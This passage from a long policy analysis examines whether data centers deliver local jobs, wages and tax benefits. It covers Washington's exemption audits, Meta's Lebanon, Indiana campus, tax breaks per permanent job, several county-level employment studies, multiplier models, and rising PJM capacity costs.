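| State | $45.2 million | $4.2 million | 91% |
| Local governments | $12.1 million | $17.7 million | 41% |
| Total | $57.4 million | $21.9 million | 72% |

The auditors could not objectively determine the true share. If it was between 41% and 91%, local communities came out ahead while the state lost money, as may have happened in Virginia. For public budgets, the break-even points are somewhat higher than these, because under the levy limit much of the data centers' property tax replaced tax that their neighbors would have paid.

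The audit still recommended keeping the exemption because the legislature had defined success as growth in the rural tax base, which is a very easy test to pass. Matt Gardner of the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a think tank that favors higher corporate taxes, told ProPublica, "You build an outhouse, that's got some value."

The audit's findings on jobs were less encouraging. The companies had to create a total of only 260 jobs, at a cost of about $205,000 per job each year. Using a model, the auditors estimated that spending the same money on public services would support 1,057 jobs. To match that total, each data center job would have to support about three others.

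The state has published little about what happened next, and state law keeps job counts for individual sites confidential. Companies saved more than $117 million through the exemption in 2023. Microsoft, the biggest beneficiary, told the reporters it employed 417 people in its Washington data centers. The audit committee canceled a review of the rural exemption in 2023 and said the next one might not happen until 2034.

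### The urban audit and the governor's proposal

In 2022 Washington added a separate exemption for King, Pierce and Snohomish counties, around Seattle. JLARC's *2026 tax preference review* (2026) estimates that companies there saved $42.4 million from 2023 to 2026, or $800,000 for each of the 53 permanent jobs they reported, which the state hadn't verified. They also reported nearly 300 temporary construction jobs. Because nobody had built a new data center with the exemption, the auditor recommended letting it expire.

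The owner of Centeris, a colocation data center in Puyallup, told the workgroup that the exemption was why its property went from vacant to fully occupied. The project employed 130 electricians over 21 months, and Centeris now has 21 full-time employees, not counting its tenants' staff and contractors. The audit also found that data centers paid more property tax after refurbishment.

On November 30, 2026, Governor Bob Ferguson proposed ending the remaining exemption, which covers new data centers. The Washington Governor's Office expects this to raise more than $25 million a year (*Governor Ferguson announces plan to end data center tax breaks*, 2026). Ferguson will include the proposal in his 2027–2029 budget.

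A sales tax change that already took effect on July 1 may matter more for Quincy. Rural data centers must now pay sales tax on replacement servers, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Washington DOR Modifies Sales and Use Tax Exemption for Rural Data Centers* (2026). In GeekWire (2026), the Data Center Coalition's Dan Diorio called the law a "self-inflicted hit to the state's economy" and predicted that it would reduce jobs and tax revenue. If companies keep replacing their servers, local governments will collect roughly a fifth of the new sales tax, based on the split in the 2017 audit. If companies use old servers longer or install new ones in Oregon, Quincy's tax base will shrink, and the levy limit will shift more of the property tax back to homeowners.

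## Lebanon, Indiana, and other sites: how many jobs remain after construction

Quincy's data centers employ about 900 people in all. Lebanon, a small city northwest of Indianapolis, expects about 300 permanent jobs from a campus that will cost more than $10 billion. In an article about Trump's post, Gioino compared those 300 jobs with the more than 4,000 workers on the site at the height of construction, or about 13 construction jobs for each permanent one.

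The campus belongs to Meta, Facebook's parent company, which broke ground on ten data center buildings and three support buildings on February 11, 2026. Both job figures are forecasts, although Gioino gave them in the present tense. Meta (2026) expects more than 4,000 construction jobs at the peak and about 300 operational jobs. The state published the same forecasts in the Indiana Economic Development Corporation's *Gov. Braun Breaks Ground on $10B Meta Data Center Campus* (2026).

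As in Abilene, the promised investment has grown faster than the promised jobs. When Lebanon's city council approved the deal in 2024, the mayor said the investment could reach up to $4.8 billion in six phases, with up to 50 workers in the first, according to IBJ's *Meta’s planned $800M investment in Lebanon could lead to $4.8B, mayor says*. WRTV's *Plans for Meta data center at Lebanon LEAP District advance* reported a forecast at the time of around 200 jobs at the finished campus. That was $24 million of investment per job, compared with more than $33 million under the current plan.

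The city agreed to waive half of Meta's real property tax for ten years and all the tax on its equipment for 35 years. Loudoun gets most of its data center revenue from the equipment tax that Lebanon waived. Lebanon still expected about $114.6 million over 15 years from the first phase, including $1.5 million a year that Meta owes for each phase it completes. The state added a 35-year sales tax exemption, which extends to 50 years once Meta makes about $6.4 billion in eligible investments. State officials say Meta can claim the benefits only after it invests and creates jobs, but the terms they announced set minimums for investment and none for jobs.

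### Building the campus

Surveyors and equipment operators clear and level the land, and other crews put up steel frames and concrete walls. Electricians then install cables, electrical equipment and generators, while pipefitters and air-conditioning technicians install the cooling systems. Industry representatives told Virginia's JLARC that one building takes 12 to 18 months to build, with about 1,500 workers on site at the peak. A campus can take five years or more.

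Peak employment is a poor measure of the total amount of work, because each trade works on only part of the project. Microsoft (2025) reports more than 510 jobs at the peak and about 2.1 million hours of work for the data centers it is building around Chicago. At 2,080 hours a year, that is roughly 1,000 job-years, or two years of work for the peak crew. If construction employment in Lebanon averages half its peak for five years, it will provide 10,000 job-years, as many as the 300 permanent jobs would provide in 33 years.

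Michael Hicks, an economist at Ball State University in Indiana, said that hotels near the sites fill up but that many workers stay only about three weeks to do their part, according to The Verge Today. In February, neither Meta nor the state estimated how many of Lebanon's construction workers would come from outside the area. Many of them can commute from Indianapolis, which should spare Lebanon some of Abilene's housing trouble. Meta's campus in rural Richland Parish, Louisiana, will probably need more workers from outside the area. It will have 7,500 construction jobs at its peak, according to *Meta commits $50B to Louisiana data center, surrounding region* (Thibault, 2026).

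Construction jobs pay well, especially for people without a college degree. JLARC found that an electrician in Virginia starts at about $24 an hour and can make about $56 once fully trained, or $116,000 a year before overtime. Nationally, construction workers earned 20.4% more per hour than the private-sector average in March 2026, according to the contractors' association AGC.

Construction workers depend on other data center projects nearby for work after a campus is finished. George Mason University (2022) found that specialized contractors in Northern Virginia have had continuous work on new data centers and expansions. JLARC likewise reported that many workers can stay in the state and move to another data center job when one ends. A single campus can't provide the same continuity. Lebanon's ten buildings could keep an electrician busy for years if Meta staggers them, but after that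 the electrician will have to commute to another site or return to other kinds of construction.

There is building work besides data centers. According to AGC, data center construction was at an annual rate of $59.3 billion in May 2026, up 23% from a year earlier but only 8% of private nonresidential construction. A slump in data center construction would hurt most where contractors have specialized in it, as in Northern Virginia.

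### The building unions' case

To a building trades union, it matters little that these jobs are temporary, because a construction career is a series of temporary jobs. The best evidence for this view comes from apprenticeships. An electrical workers' union in Northern Virginia told JLARC that demand from data centers had helped expand its program from 300 apprentices per training course to 500. The additional apprentices will still have their trade after construction ends, but they aren't included in counts of a data center's permanent staff.

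In August 2026, Meta and North America's Building Trades Unions, the umbrella group for construction unions, announced a partnership to train people to build and maintain AI infrastructure (Compton, 2026, *Meta taps skilled trades workers to power America’s AI infrastructure boom*). In a sympathetic opinion column, *Meta partners with trade unions to build AI data centers*, Zito (2026) took the deal as a sign that Meta knows how much AI depends on the trades. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta partners with North America’s Building Trades Unions*, pointed out that the announcement came as local opinion was turning against data centers.

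Two months earlier, Meta had set aside $115 million for a construction training academy with free courses and guaranteed jobs (Loria, 2026, *Meta earmarks $115M for workforce academy to support data center construction*). Indianapolis is one of four locations for Meta's training (Wright, 2026, *Meta starts data center workforce development program in Indiana*), so some of Lebanon's builders may be local people new to the trade.

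A newly trained electrician adds a job to the region, while one hired away from another project does not. The unions are right that this training benefits their members, but that doesn't show how much the host town benefits, since much of the pay goes to workers who live elsewhere.

### Who works in a finished data center

JLARC found that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center has about 50 full-time workers, or one for every 5,000 square feet. Some distribution centers have one for every 650 square feet. About half of the data center workers work directly for the data center company or its tenants, as facility managers, engineers, data technicians and maintenance staff. The other half are contractors, including electricians, pipefitters and security guards. Average pay across both groups is about $100,000 a year in Virginia.

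Microsoft also reports about 50 employees per building, working in shifts around the clock. At that rate, Lebanon's ten data center buildings would need about 500 people. Meta's forecast of 300 may leave out some contractors, or the newer buildings may need fewer staff.

Meta's older campuses make its forecast believable. Meta's website lists 400 jobs in Altoona, Iowa, according to Straight Arrow's *The big reason small cities want data centers*. Other large sites have far fewer. The Nevada Independent reported that Vantage Data Centers expected more than 4,000 temporary construction jobs at a 1.1-million-square-foot facility near Reno, followed by 73 permanent jobs within a decade, or about one for every 15,000 square feet.

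Lebanon's 300 jobs for 1,000 megawatts come to 30 per 100 megawatts, the top of the usual range for colocation centers, although towns often hear that hyperscale campuses like Lebanon's employ more people. Colocation centers typically need 20 to 30 permanent staff per 100 megawatts of capacity, according to a Governing article that the Maryland county association MACo summarized.

Kasia Tarczynska of Good Jobs First said many of these jobs go to people who live outside the community, according to the Washington Examiner's *Large Wisconsin data center tax breaks make benefits unclear*.

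### What each permanent job costs in tax breaks

The cost per job varies enormously, partly because some figures are promises and others are counts.

| Site | Investment | Peak construction jobs | Permanent jobs | Tax break per permanent job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Lebanon, Indiana | over $10 billion | over 4,000 (forecast) | about 300 (forecast) | about $1.6 million (estimate) |
| Meta, Richland Parish, Louisiana | $50 billion | 7,500 (forecast) | 500 or more (original forecast) | up to $20 million |
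| Meta, Sarpy County, Nebraska | over $2.5 billion | over 1,300 | over 300 (reported as created) | not given |
| Microsoft, Illinois | not given | not given | 20 (news report) | $1.9 million |
| JPMorgan Chase, Orangeburg, New York, first facility | not given | not given | 25 (reported count) | $1.5 million |
| JPMorgan Chase, Orangeburg, expansion | about $1 billion | over 1,400 (forecast) | 1 (promise) | $77 million |

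The Lebanon estimate applies Indiana's 7% sales tax to the first round of equipment, assuming equipment makes up 68% of the investment, as in Virginia. It leaves out the property tax abatements and decades of replacement servers, so the full cost will be higher.

Route Fifty's *Big Tech wants to build a data center in your city* (2026) cites a New York Times report of up to $10 billion in tax breaks in Louisiana. The figure of 500 jobs dates from when Meta planned to spend $10 billion, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana*. The plan is now five times as expensive, and any extra hiring would lower the cost per job.

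The Sarpy County figures come from the caption of a photograph that Meta supplied for Bahar and Wright's *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets*. The project began in 2017 and required about $8 million of investment per permanent job, a quarter of what Lebanon's will require.

Tech Brew took the Microsoft figures, 20 jobs for a tax break of more than $38 million, from CNBC. Microsoft's fact sheet gives only a total of about 200 workers at its Illinois sites, so it can't confirm or contradict those figures. If the 20 are direct employees, a similar number of contractors may work alongside them, which would roughly halve the cost per job.

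JPMorgan's data center is the best-documented case. The watchdog group Reinvent Albany based its analysis, *NY Taxpayers Spend $77M for One JP Morgan Data Center Job*, on the local development agency's own documents. According to those documents, the bank can avoid up to $76.7 million in sales tax on $916 million of equipment in return for one full-time job.

But the deal is for an expansion. *This Data Center Is Getting a $77 Million Tax Break* (Kinniburgh, 2026) reports that the bank's first facility, next door, had 25 workers at the last report, compared with the five originally promised. Counting both facilities, the site has received or will receive about $113 million for 26 jobs, or $4.4 million each. That is still about six times the $736,000 per job that Reinvent Albany calculates for Micron's planned chip factory near Syracuse, one of New York's most controversial subsidies.

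Steven Porath, who runs the development agency, told Kinniburgh that cost per job is an "outdated" test. He said union electricians and other tradespeople would keep coming back for upgrades, and he expects more than $100 million in local economic benefits. He also pointed out that the site brought in no taxes when it was an abandoned psychiatric hospital and now helps fund the schools. But the bank pays about $600,000 a year in lieu of property tax, so those payments would take nearly 130 years to equal the new sales tax break. The agency also earns at least $2.3 million in commission on the deal, more than twice its annual budget.

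### How much job requirements achieve

Data center companies in Illinois had created 534 of a projected 591 permanent jobs by the end of 2024, all paying at least 120% of the county's average wage, according to the University of Illinois' *Data center growth in Illinois spurs debate over energy reliability and affordability*. The companies must report new jobs to the Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity every year.

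However, the 534 projected jobs were spread across 27 projects, or about 20 each. Companies had committed to 731 jobs and $10.7 billion of investment by the end of 2025, with tax breaks worth 6.25% of the investment, Capitol News Illinois reported. The tax breaks come to about $915,000 per job. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, required 31 jobs for a $576 million data center, according to MinnPost's *Do data centers have low rates of permanent job creation* (2026).

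Two New York legislators want to cap local development agencies' subsidies at $500,000 per job. Every deal in the table with a known or estimated cost would exceed that limit.

### Where the $54 million figure comes from

Virginia data centers have created one permanent job for every $54 million invested since 2020, according to Food & Water Watch's *Artificial Jobs* (2026). The group, which wants a national moratorium on data centers, calculated this from the investments and direct permanent jobs that Virginia's business recruitment agency had announced. For projects in other industries, the figure was $322,000 per job.

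Announcements can miss expansions and contractors. The jobs announced since 1990 total about 5,400, while JLARC counted more than 8,000 full-time workers in Virginia's data centers in fiscal 2023. Doubling the job count to allow for this would still leave $27 million per job. Even the industry-backed Northern Virginia Technology Council's totals through 2023 work out to $16.7 million per job.

Servers account for most of the gap between data centers and other projects, because a company can spend billions on chips without needing many more people to look after them. The $54 million is the company's money, so the tax break per job is a more useful number for taxpayers.

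MinnPost compared the $54 million with an average of 17 jobs per $1 million across the economy, which implies that other investments create more than 900 times as many jobs per dollar. Gioino repeated the comparison, but the two figures count jobs differently. The 17 comes from Bell's *Understanding the True Benefits of Both Energy Efficiency and Job Creation*, which uses a 2011 economic model. It counts each year of work for one person as a job and includes indirect and induced jobs. The Virginia figure counts only direct jobs that are meant to last. The fair comparison is with the $322,000, which makes the gap about 168 times.

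Data centers would look much better by Bell's measure. In the same model, each $1 million of construction spending supports about 20 job-years. If a fifth of the $54 million goes to construction, as JLARC found for Virginia, that spending would support about 220 job-years, or perhaps 150 after adjusting for inflation, in addition to the one permanent job.

The industry's national totals, by contrast, are too high. PricewaterhouseCoopers, in a study for the Data Center Coalition, put direct employment at 603,000 in 2023. Food & Water Watch objects that the study counted everyone in the federal category of data processing and web hosting, much of which is office work. Virginia has about a third of the country's data center capacity but only 4% of the jobs in that category. Food & Water Watch estimates that as few as 23,000 people had permanent data center jobs in 2024. JLARC's count supports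 a similar figure. If 8,000 workers run a third of the country's capacity, about 24,000 would run all of it.

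## What studies of many counties find about jobs and wages

Counting a data center's staff leaves out any jobs the center creates elsewhere in the county. Economists look for those jobs by comparing employment across many counties. Their estimates range from almost no lasting gain to a rise of about 4% in a county's total employment, and much of the disagreement comes from how they choose the counties to compare.

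Data center companies tend to pick places that are already growing. In research for Brookings, the economists Dany Bahar and Greg Wright studied 93 counties that got their first large data center between 2008 and 2024. From 2003 to 2007, before the data centers opened, private employment grew by 13.6% in those counties, compared with 7.8% in other counties. In a simple comparison of the two groups, data centers appeared to increase jobs by 14.6%. When the economists compared each host county with places that had been growing at a similar pace, the estimate fell to 4.2%.

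### Matching counties by their earlier growth

The 4.2% comes from the first version of their paper, in May 2026, which used about 770 data centers. For each host county, Bahar and Wright built a "synthetic" county by blending the employment records of several counties without a large data center. They chose the blend that had followed the host's path most closely in earlier years, and used its later growth to estimate what the host would have done anyway. Six years after the first data center opened, host counties had 4.2% more private jobs than their blends, and 10.9% more construction jobs. For the median host county, that meant about 4,400 extra jobs in all. (Loudoun isn't part of this result, because the study left out places that already had large data centers before 2008.)

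Several details in the paper suggest that 4.2% is too high. The gap between host counties and their blends was only about 0.4% in the opening year, then widened gradually. Suppliers arriving over time would produce that pattern, but so would faster growth that was going to happen anyway. Host counties had been growing roughly 1.4 percentage points a year faster than others, and an advantage of 0.7 points a year would explain the whole effect after six years. The matching removed only part of the difference in growth from 2003 to 2007, although employment in host counties and their blends followed nearly identical paths in the last three years before opening.

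The number of data centers also made little difference. By another of the paper's methods, counties with one large data center and counties with four or more both gained 4% to 5% in total employment. If data centers were causing the gains, counties with more of them should usually have gained more jobs.

The job total is also hard to explain. The median host county had two large data centers. Even if each employed 200 people, the top of the paper's range for hyperscale facilities, every data center job would have to support ten others to reach 4,400. Bahar and Wright cite benchmarks from other research of about 1.6 extra local jobs for each manufacturing job and 2.5 for each high-tech job.

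The result for any one county is very uncertain. Bahar and Wright gave 300 counties without data centers made-up opening dates and ran the same calculation. In about 63% of them, employment differed from the blend by at least as much as it did in the average host county. This is a harsh test, because single counties vary much more than an average of 90 does. But local officials have to decide for a single county, and the paper's range of likely effects for one county ran, on average, from 9% fewer jobs to 19% more.

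### Canceled projects as a comparison

Bahar and Wright have since changed their comparison, and the estimated gain is now much smaller. Their Brookings article, dated August 10, 2026, now includes revised results from about 1,500 data centers. They compare places where a company opened its first large data center with places where a company announced one and then canceled it (52 projects).

This is probably a better comparison, because a company had already decided that both sets of places had the power, land and fiber it needed, and perhaps the growth prospects too. An ordinary county with a similar employment record may never have been a candidate.

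Over the first decade of operations, employment in data processing rose by 56% and in telecommunications by 43%, according to Brookings. Because few people worked in these industries to begin with, the increases come to roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical host county.

The first version's 4,400 jobs covered all private employment, so the revised figure of 200 is better compared with the first version's estimate for the information sector, which includes both data processing and telecommunications. That estimate was about 500 jobs in the median county, which makes the drop 60% to 80%. The revised article gives no estimate for total private employment, so a gain beyond the information sector remains possible, but the article no longer supports the claim of 4% to 5%. Straight Arrow's *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact* still repeated that claim in August.

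The same article described Bahar and Wright's work with satellite images, which fits the smaller number better. Economists use light at night as a rough measure of economic activity. Wright said a big factory tends to light up the surrounding community over time, while a data center produces "a localized dot" that doesn't spread. This is supporting evidence at best, because satellites can't detect new hires in offices that were already lit.

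The new design relies on only 52 canceled projects, and companies cancel for reasons that may also affect the local economy. If a company canceled because a planned power line was never built or a local industry failed, that place might have done badly anyway, and the comparison would overstate the benefits of data centers. It would understate them if residents of a prosperous suburb blocked the project. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all donate to Brookings, but the revision made the results less favorable to them.

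### Whether cities gain more than rural areas

Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng, business researchers at Georgia Tech, find a larger average effect in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities and rural economies barely feel* (2026). They compared counties, before and after their first data center opened, with similar counties that had none. They found that employment was about 0.9% higher in the first three years and roughly 3.5% higher in the longer term. The number of businesses rose by 4.7% and building permits by 16.1%.

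Nearly all of the gain was in cities and suburbs. Employment in metropolitan counties rose by about 4.1%, while the effect on jobs and wages in less populous counties was negligible. Georgia Tech's *The economic impact of data centers* explains that metropolitan areas gain more because they already have the contractors, equipment suppliers and engineers that a data center hires, and shops where their employees spend money. A rural county has to bring in many of these services from elsewhere, and the data center itself often has fewer than 100 permanent workers. Yue and Zeng did find a small drop in rural unemployment.

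This explanation is plausible and matches accounts of traveling construction crews in places like Abilene. But as with Bahar and Wright's first result, data centers may not have caused the metropolitan gains. The gains build up gradually, and a city that attracts data centers may also be attracting software companies, hospitals and new residents for other reasons. Yue and Zeng matched host counties with similar ones, but this helps only to the extent that the matched counties would have grown similarly without data centers.

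In the first version of their paper, Bahar and Wright found the opposite pattern, with a gain of 5.6% in "rural" counties and 3.3% in "urban" ones. These labels are misleading. They split their host counties in half by size, and the median host county had around 100,000 private jobs, so the "rural" half includes some medium-sized cities. The difference between the two halves is also small enough to be chance. Yue and Zeng's result is better evidence about truly rural places.

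Quincy has done much better than the typical rural host, but it has a cluster of data centers. Yue and Zeng also found larger total gains in counties that attracted several data centers within five years of the first.

### New jobs and reshuffled jobs in Texas

Michael Hicks, the Ball State economist who described the short stays of construction workers in Indiana, is the most skeptical of these researchers. In an October column about his study of Texas, Hicks (2025) wrote that data centers have "almost no local economic effects, with one possible exception".

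Texas publishes a dated list of data centers that receive its tax breaks. *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, by Hicks, combines this list with quarterly employment records for the state's 254 counties from 2000 to 2024. Its main method compares the change in employment when a county gets a data center with the change in other counties over the same period. This comparison works only if the two groups had been growing at the same pace beforehand, so Hicks tested for that separately in each industry.

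The main method failed the test for total employment and for construction as a whole, so Hicks relied on a second method that tracks employment for two years before and after each opening. It showed no clear net gain in either. The main method worked for companies that put up nonresidential buildings, which added about 195 jobs for each new data center. It showed no gain in the information sector, and its estimate of 153 jobs in data processing was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

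Hicks concludes that data centers hire people but that other jobs in the same sector disappear, leaving no net increase. Since 2010 the country has lost 294,000 jobs in wired telecommunications and gained 256,000 in data processing, and he suspects that many of the same people are doing similar work under a new industry code.

Hicks's estimate of 153 jobs is near the middle of Bahar and Wright's revised range of 100 to 200. He treats it as zero because it is so uncertain, but for the same reason he can't rule out a gain of that size. The two studies' estimates are therefore much closer than their conclusions. Either way, Hicks has a good case for his main recommendation, that states should stop justifying tax breaks for data centers by the jobs they create.

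Industry codes are a problem for everyone who studies this. In *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers*, a companion note to the first version of their paper, Bahar and Wright (2026) estimated that employment in "other information services", mostly internet publishing and search, rose by 49% in counties with hyperscale facilities. The estimate was a 123% increase when they used only the years before a 2017 change in the codes, and a 61% decrease in a small sample from after the change. A change in the codes also affects counties without data centers, so it doesn't necessarily bias the comparison, but estimates that vary this much are a poor basis for a forecast.

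### Using old fiber routes to isolate the effect

Another way around the problem is to find what economists call an instrument, something that drew data centers to a county but did not otherwise affect its economy. If counties near an old fiber-optic route got more data centers only because of the route, and later had more jobs, the data centers are the likely cause.

Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, a working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research. The May version covers 1995 to 2020 and uses two historical measures for each county, its distance from a long-haul fiber hub and its share of the country's urban college population in 1980. They combined these with the growth of data centers abroad, which no American county could have influenced. They found that when a county's data center revenue grew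 to about 2.7 times its earlier level, total employment rose by 3.9%.

The college measure is hard to accept as an instrument. Cities with many educated people in 1980 have prospered since then for many reasons, and the paper's results seem to include some of that prosperity. In one check, having a data center went with 17.5% more jobs and with house prices that rose by an extra 77% of their 1995 level, effects too large for a data center to have caused. When the economists compared counties only with others in the same state, the 3.9% estimate fell to 2.6% and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

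In the revised paper, Alvarez and colleagues replace both measures with terrain that made long-distance fiber routes cheap to build, often along railroads, and points where a data center could connect to the fiber. The new instrument doesn't systematically predict how counties were doing before the data center boom, which is reassuring. They still find lasting gains in employment and the number of businesses, higher wages, and a construction boost that is stronger early on. Some doubt remains because railroads and easy terrain also attract warehouses and factories, but this is the best evidence that the gain in total employment doesn't just reflect where companies choose to build.

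### What the percentages mean in jobs

The same percentage gain in jobs adds far more jobs in a large county than in a small one. In the first version of Bahar and Wright's data, the median county with only hyperscale facilities had about 36,400 private jobs before the facilities arrived, and the median county with only colocation facilities had about 366,000. The table applies each result to counties of those two sizes.

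| Study | County with 36,400 jobs | County with 366,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Bahar and Wright, first version (4.2%) | 1,500 | 15,400 |
| Bahar and Wright, revised | 100 to 200 in a typical county | 100 to 200 in a typical county |
| Yue and Zeng, first three years (0.9% on average) | 330 | 3,300 |
| Yue and Zeng, longer term | near zero if rural, 1,500 if metropolitan | 15,000 |
| Alvarez and colleagues, May version (3.9%, for 2.7 times the revenue) | 1,400 | 14,300 |
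| Hicks, data processing only | 153 per data center, not distinguishable from zero | the same |

The figures for the small county are at least possible. Bahar and Wright's median hyperscale county had four large data centers. If each employed 125 people, a total gain of about 1,640 jobs would mean 2.3 other jobs for every data center job, which is close to the high-tech benchmark. (The ratio depends heavily on the staffing assumption. It is 4.5 with 75 workers in each data center and about 1 with 200.)

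The figures for the large county are much harder to believe. If five data centers there employed 200 people each, each job would have to support 14 others to reach 15,000. The same percentage increase means more jobs in a larger county, but a data center doesn't need more staff because the county is larger. Yue and Zeng's estimate includes later data centers as well as the first, which makes it slightly more plausible. More likely, much of the 4.1% in metropolitan counties is growth that happened at the same time as the data centers but wasn't caused by them.

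Comparisons like these also can't detect small effects in large places. A gain of 200 jobs is 0.05% of employment in the larger county, far less than ordinary differences in growth between counties. The estimates for data processing are therefore more useful than those for total employment, even though they leave out restaurants and shops. For the same reason, the lack of a clear gain in total employment in Texas isn't strong evidence against a gain of a few hundred jobs.

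The studies also measure different things. Hicks estimates the effect of each additional data center, Yue and Zeng estimate the change after a county gets its first, and Alvarez and colleagues measure growth in revenue. A county where one data center led to ten would show a large effect in Yue and Zeng's study and a modest one in Hicks's. The studies cover different places too. Hicks covers one state, and the first version of Bahar and Wright's paper leaves out the oldest and biggest clusters.

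Most of these employment counts cover only private employers, so they miss public jobs funded by data center taxes, such as Loudoun's new county positions. Straight Arrow reports that tax revenue from Meta's project in Richland Parish, Louisiana, has let the school system pay teachers bonuses as high as $50,000.

### Wages and home prices

The studies disagree more about wages than about jobs. Yue and Zeng found that wages rose 5% in the longer term, or about $2,500 a year for someone earning $50,000. Bahar and Wright first reported a 2.8% gain after six years, with similar increases for new hires and people who already had jobs. In their revised results, wages didn't change.

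Alvarez and colleagues' May version reports a 5.9% rise in "wages", meaning the total wages that everyone in the county reported on tax returns. The number of returns also rose by 5.9%, so the average wage per return stayed about the same, which agrees with Bahar and Wright's revision. When Alvarez and colleagues compared counties within the same state, total wages grew about 1.4 percentage points more than the number of returns.

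Household income in Yue and Zeng's study rose by only 1.9%, much less than wages. One possible reason is that wages are usually recorded by where people work, and household income by where they live. If many of the best-paid workers commute from other counties, the host county's wages will rise more than its residents' income. Wright told Straight Arrow that data center jobs, especially in rural areas, often go to outsiders with specialized skills.

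Bahar and Wright's revised results show home prices rising by 2% to 5%, or $6,000 to $15,000 on a $300,000 house. Their first version found a 2% increase that could have been chance. Alvarez and colleagues found much larger increases, but their May figures probably reflect the general success of educated cities. A modest rise helps homeowners but hurts renters and people hoping to buy. If wages stay flat, a tenant who doesn't work in construction or at the data center could be slightly worse off.

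### How multiplier models reach much larger totals

Virginia's data centers account for more than 112,000 jobs, according to an industry-supported estimate. The Data Center Coalition told Straight Arrow that the industry supported 4.7 million jobs nationwide in 2023. That is about eight for each of the 603,000 direct jobs in the coalition's study, and nearly 200 for each of the roughly 24,000 permanent workers that JLARC's Virginia count implies.

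Construction accounts for most of the 74,000 jobs in JLARC's estimate for Virginia, and only 15,000 depend on running the data centers. About 8,000 of those 15,000 are the data centers' own workers. Suppliers and household spending add only about 7,000, which is less than one extra job for each data center worker. Under the same assumptions, the estimate would pass 112,000 jobs if construction grew by about two thirds and nothing else changed.

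Such models count what Hicks calls gross jobs, without subtracting the workers taken from other projects. Suppose a contractor hires 1,000 electricians and pipefitters for a data center, and 700 of them leave other local projects that nobody else is available to finish. The region has gained 300 jobs. A model that adds one supplier or household-spending job for each direct job would give 2,000, when the real gain is closer to 600. The county studies measure the 600, at least in principle, because they use total employment, which doesn't change when a worker moves from one local project to another.

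Multiplier models can produce modest job estimates. A 2019 study of Sarpy County, Nebraska, by the economist Eric Thompson used one to estimate that one data center supports 154 jobs a year during construction and 37 once it is running. Hicks praises the study, and its estimates are close to his own for the industries most directly involved.

### Why the results may not fit today's AI campuses

The first version of Bahar and Wright's paper and Hicks's study both use records that end in 2024, and the May version of Alvarez and colleagues' paper uses records that end in 2020. With records that end in 2024, economists can measure a six-year effect only for data centers that opened by 2018, well before the AI boom.

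Those data centers were much smaller than the ones now planned. Most older data centers in the United States use 1 or 2 megawatts or less, while new requests for grid connections generally exceed 100 megawatts and can approach 1,000, according to Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid (2026), in *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers*. Bahar and Wright looked only at buildings of more than 100,000 square feet, so their sample leaves out the smallest. But they put the cost of a typical hyperscale campus at $500 million to $2 billion, while Meta plans to spend more than $10 billion in Lebanon and $50 billion in Richland Parish.

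It isn't clear whether larger campuses will do more for local employment. In Bahar and Wright's first version, counties that got their first data center between 2015 and 2019 gained 6.4%, compared with 2.9% for those that got one between 2008 and 2014. They attribute the difference to larger facilities. But in Texas, Hicks found that the earlier data centers had the bigger effect. He suggests that companies may have learned to install them with fewer workers, although the later ones also had less time to affect employment.

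The construction phase will almost certainly be bigger than anything in these studies. Richland Parish expects 7,500 construction workers at the peak, more than ten times the 700 extra construction jobs that Bahar and Wright first estimated for the median host county. Many new campuses are going to remote areas with spare land and energy. West Texas now has the country's fastest growth in data centers, according to research by the real estate firm Avison Young cited by Straight Arrow. Yue and Zeng found almost no gain in jobs or wages in places like these, but none of their rural counties is likely to have had a project on this scale. A six-year result for a campus that opens in 2026 won't be available until at least 2032.

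## Electricity bills: the mid-Atlantic grid and the national studies

A tax cut is worth less to a household if data centers also raise its power bill. On the mid-Atlantic grid, data centers have added billions of dollars a year to the cost of electricity. Yet a national study found that they slightly lowered residential rates up to 2024. Both findings can be right, because the effect depends largely on whether the grid has power to spare.

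### Why a large customer can lower or raise bills

Much of an electricity bill pays for power plants, lines and substations, which cost about the same however much they are used. Suppose a utility has $800 million a year in these fixed costs, sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours and spends 4 cents on fuel for each one. It has to charge 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year pays $1,200. If a data center buys another billion kilowatt-hours and the existing plants and lines can handle it, the price drops to about 11.3 cents and the household saves $73 a year.

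But if the utility has to spend an extra $150 million a year on new plants and lines, and all customers share the cost equally, the price rises to 12.6 cents and the household pays $64 more than before. In this example, the household breaks even at $80 million of new fixed costs.

Where utilities buy power through auctions, a shortage also raises the price of every megawatt, including those from plants that have been running for decades, so customers can pay far more for almost the same supply.

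### The jump in capacity costs

PJM Interconnection runs the grid for 67 million people in Washington, D.C., and all or parts of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois. It holds an auction, called a capacity market, that pays power plants to be available in a future year. Utilities and other suppliers pass the cost on to their customers.

PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year that began in June 2024 to $269.92 for the next. The total cost rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The second total covers a larger area because Dominion's zone in Virginia rejoined the auction that year. Dominion's zone sold about 21,000 megawatts in the newest auction, which would cost about $3.4 billion a year at the zone's 2025/26 price of $444.26 per megawatt-day. Without that amount, the total still rose about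 fivefold.

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates how much data centers add to capacity costs by recalculating each auction without them. Monitoring Analytics (2026) put the amount at $23.1 billion for the three years ending in May 2028. Data centers added another $6.3 billion in the newest auction, held in July 2026, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026).

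| Year beginning in June | Price per megawatt-day | Total cost | Due to data centers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 64% |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |

(The data center amounts for the first two years come from applying the monitor's percentages to PJM's totals.)

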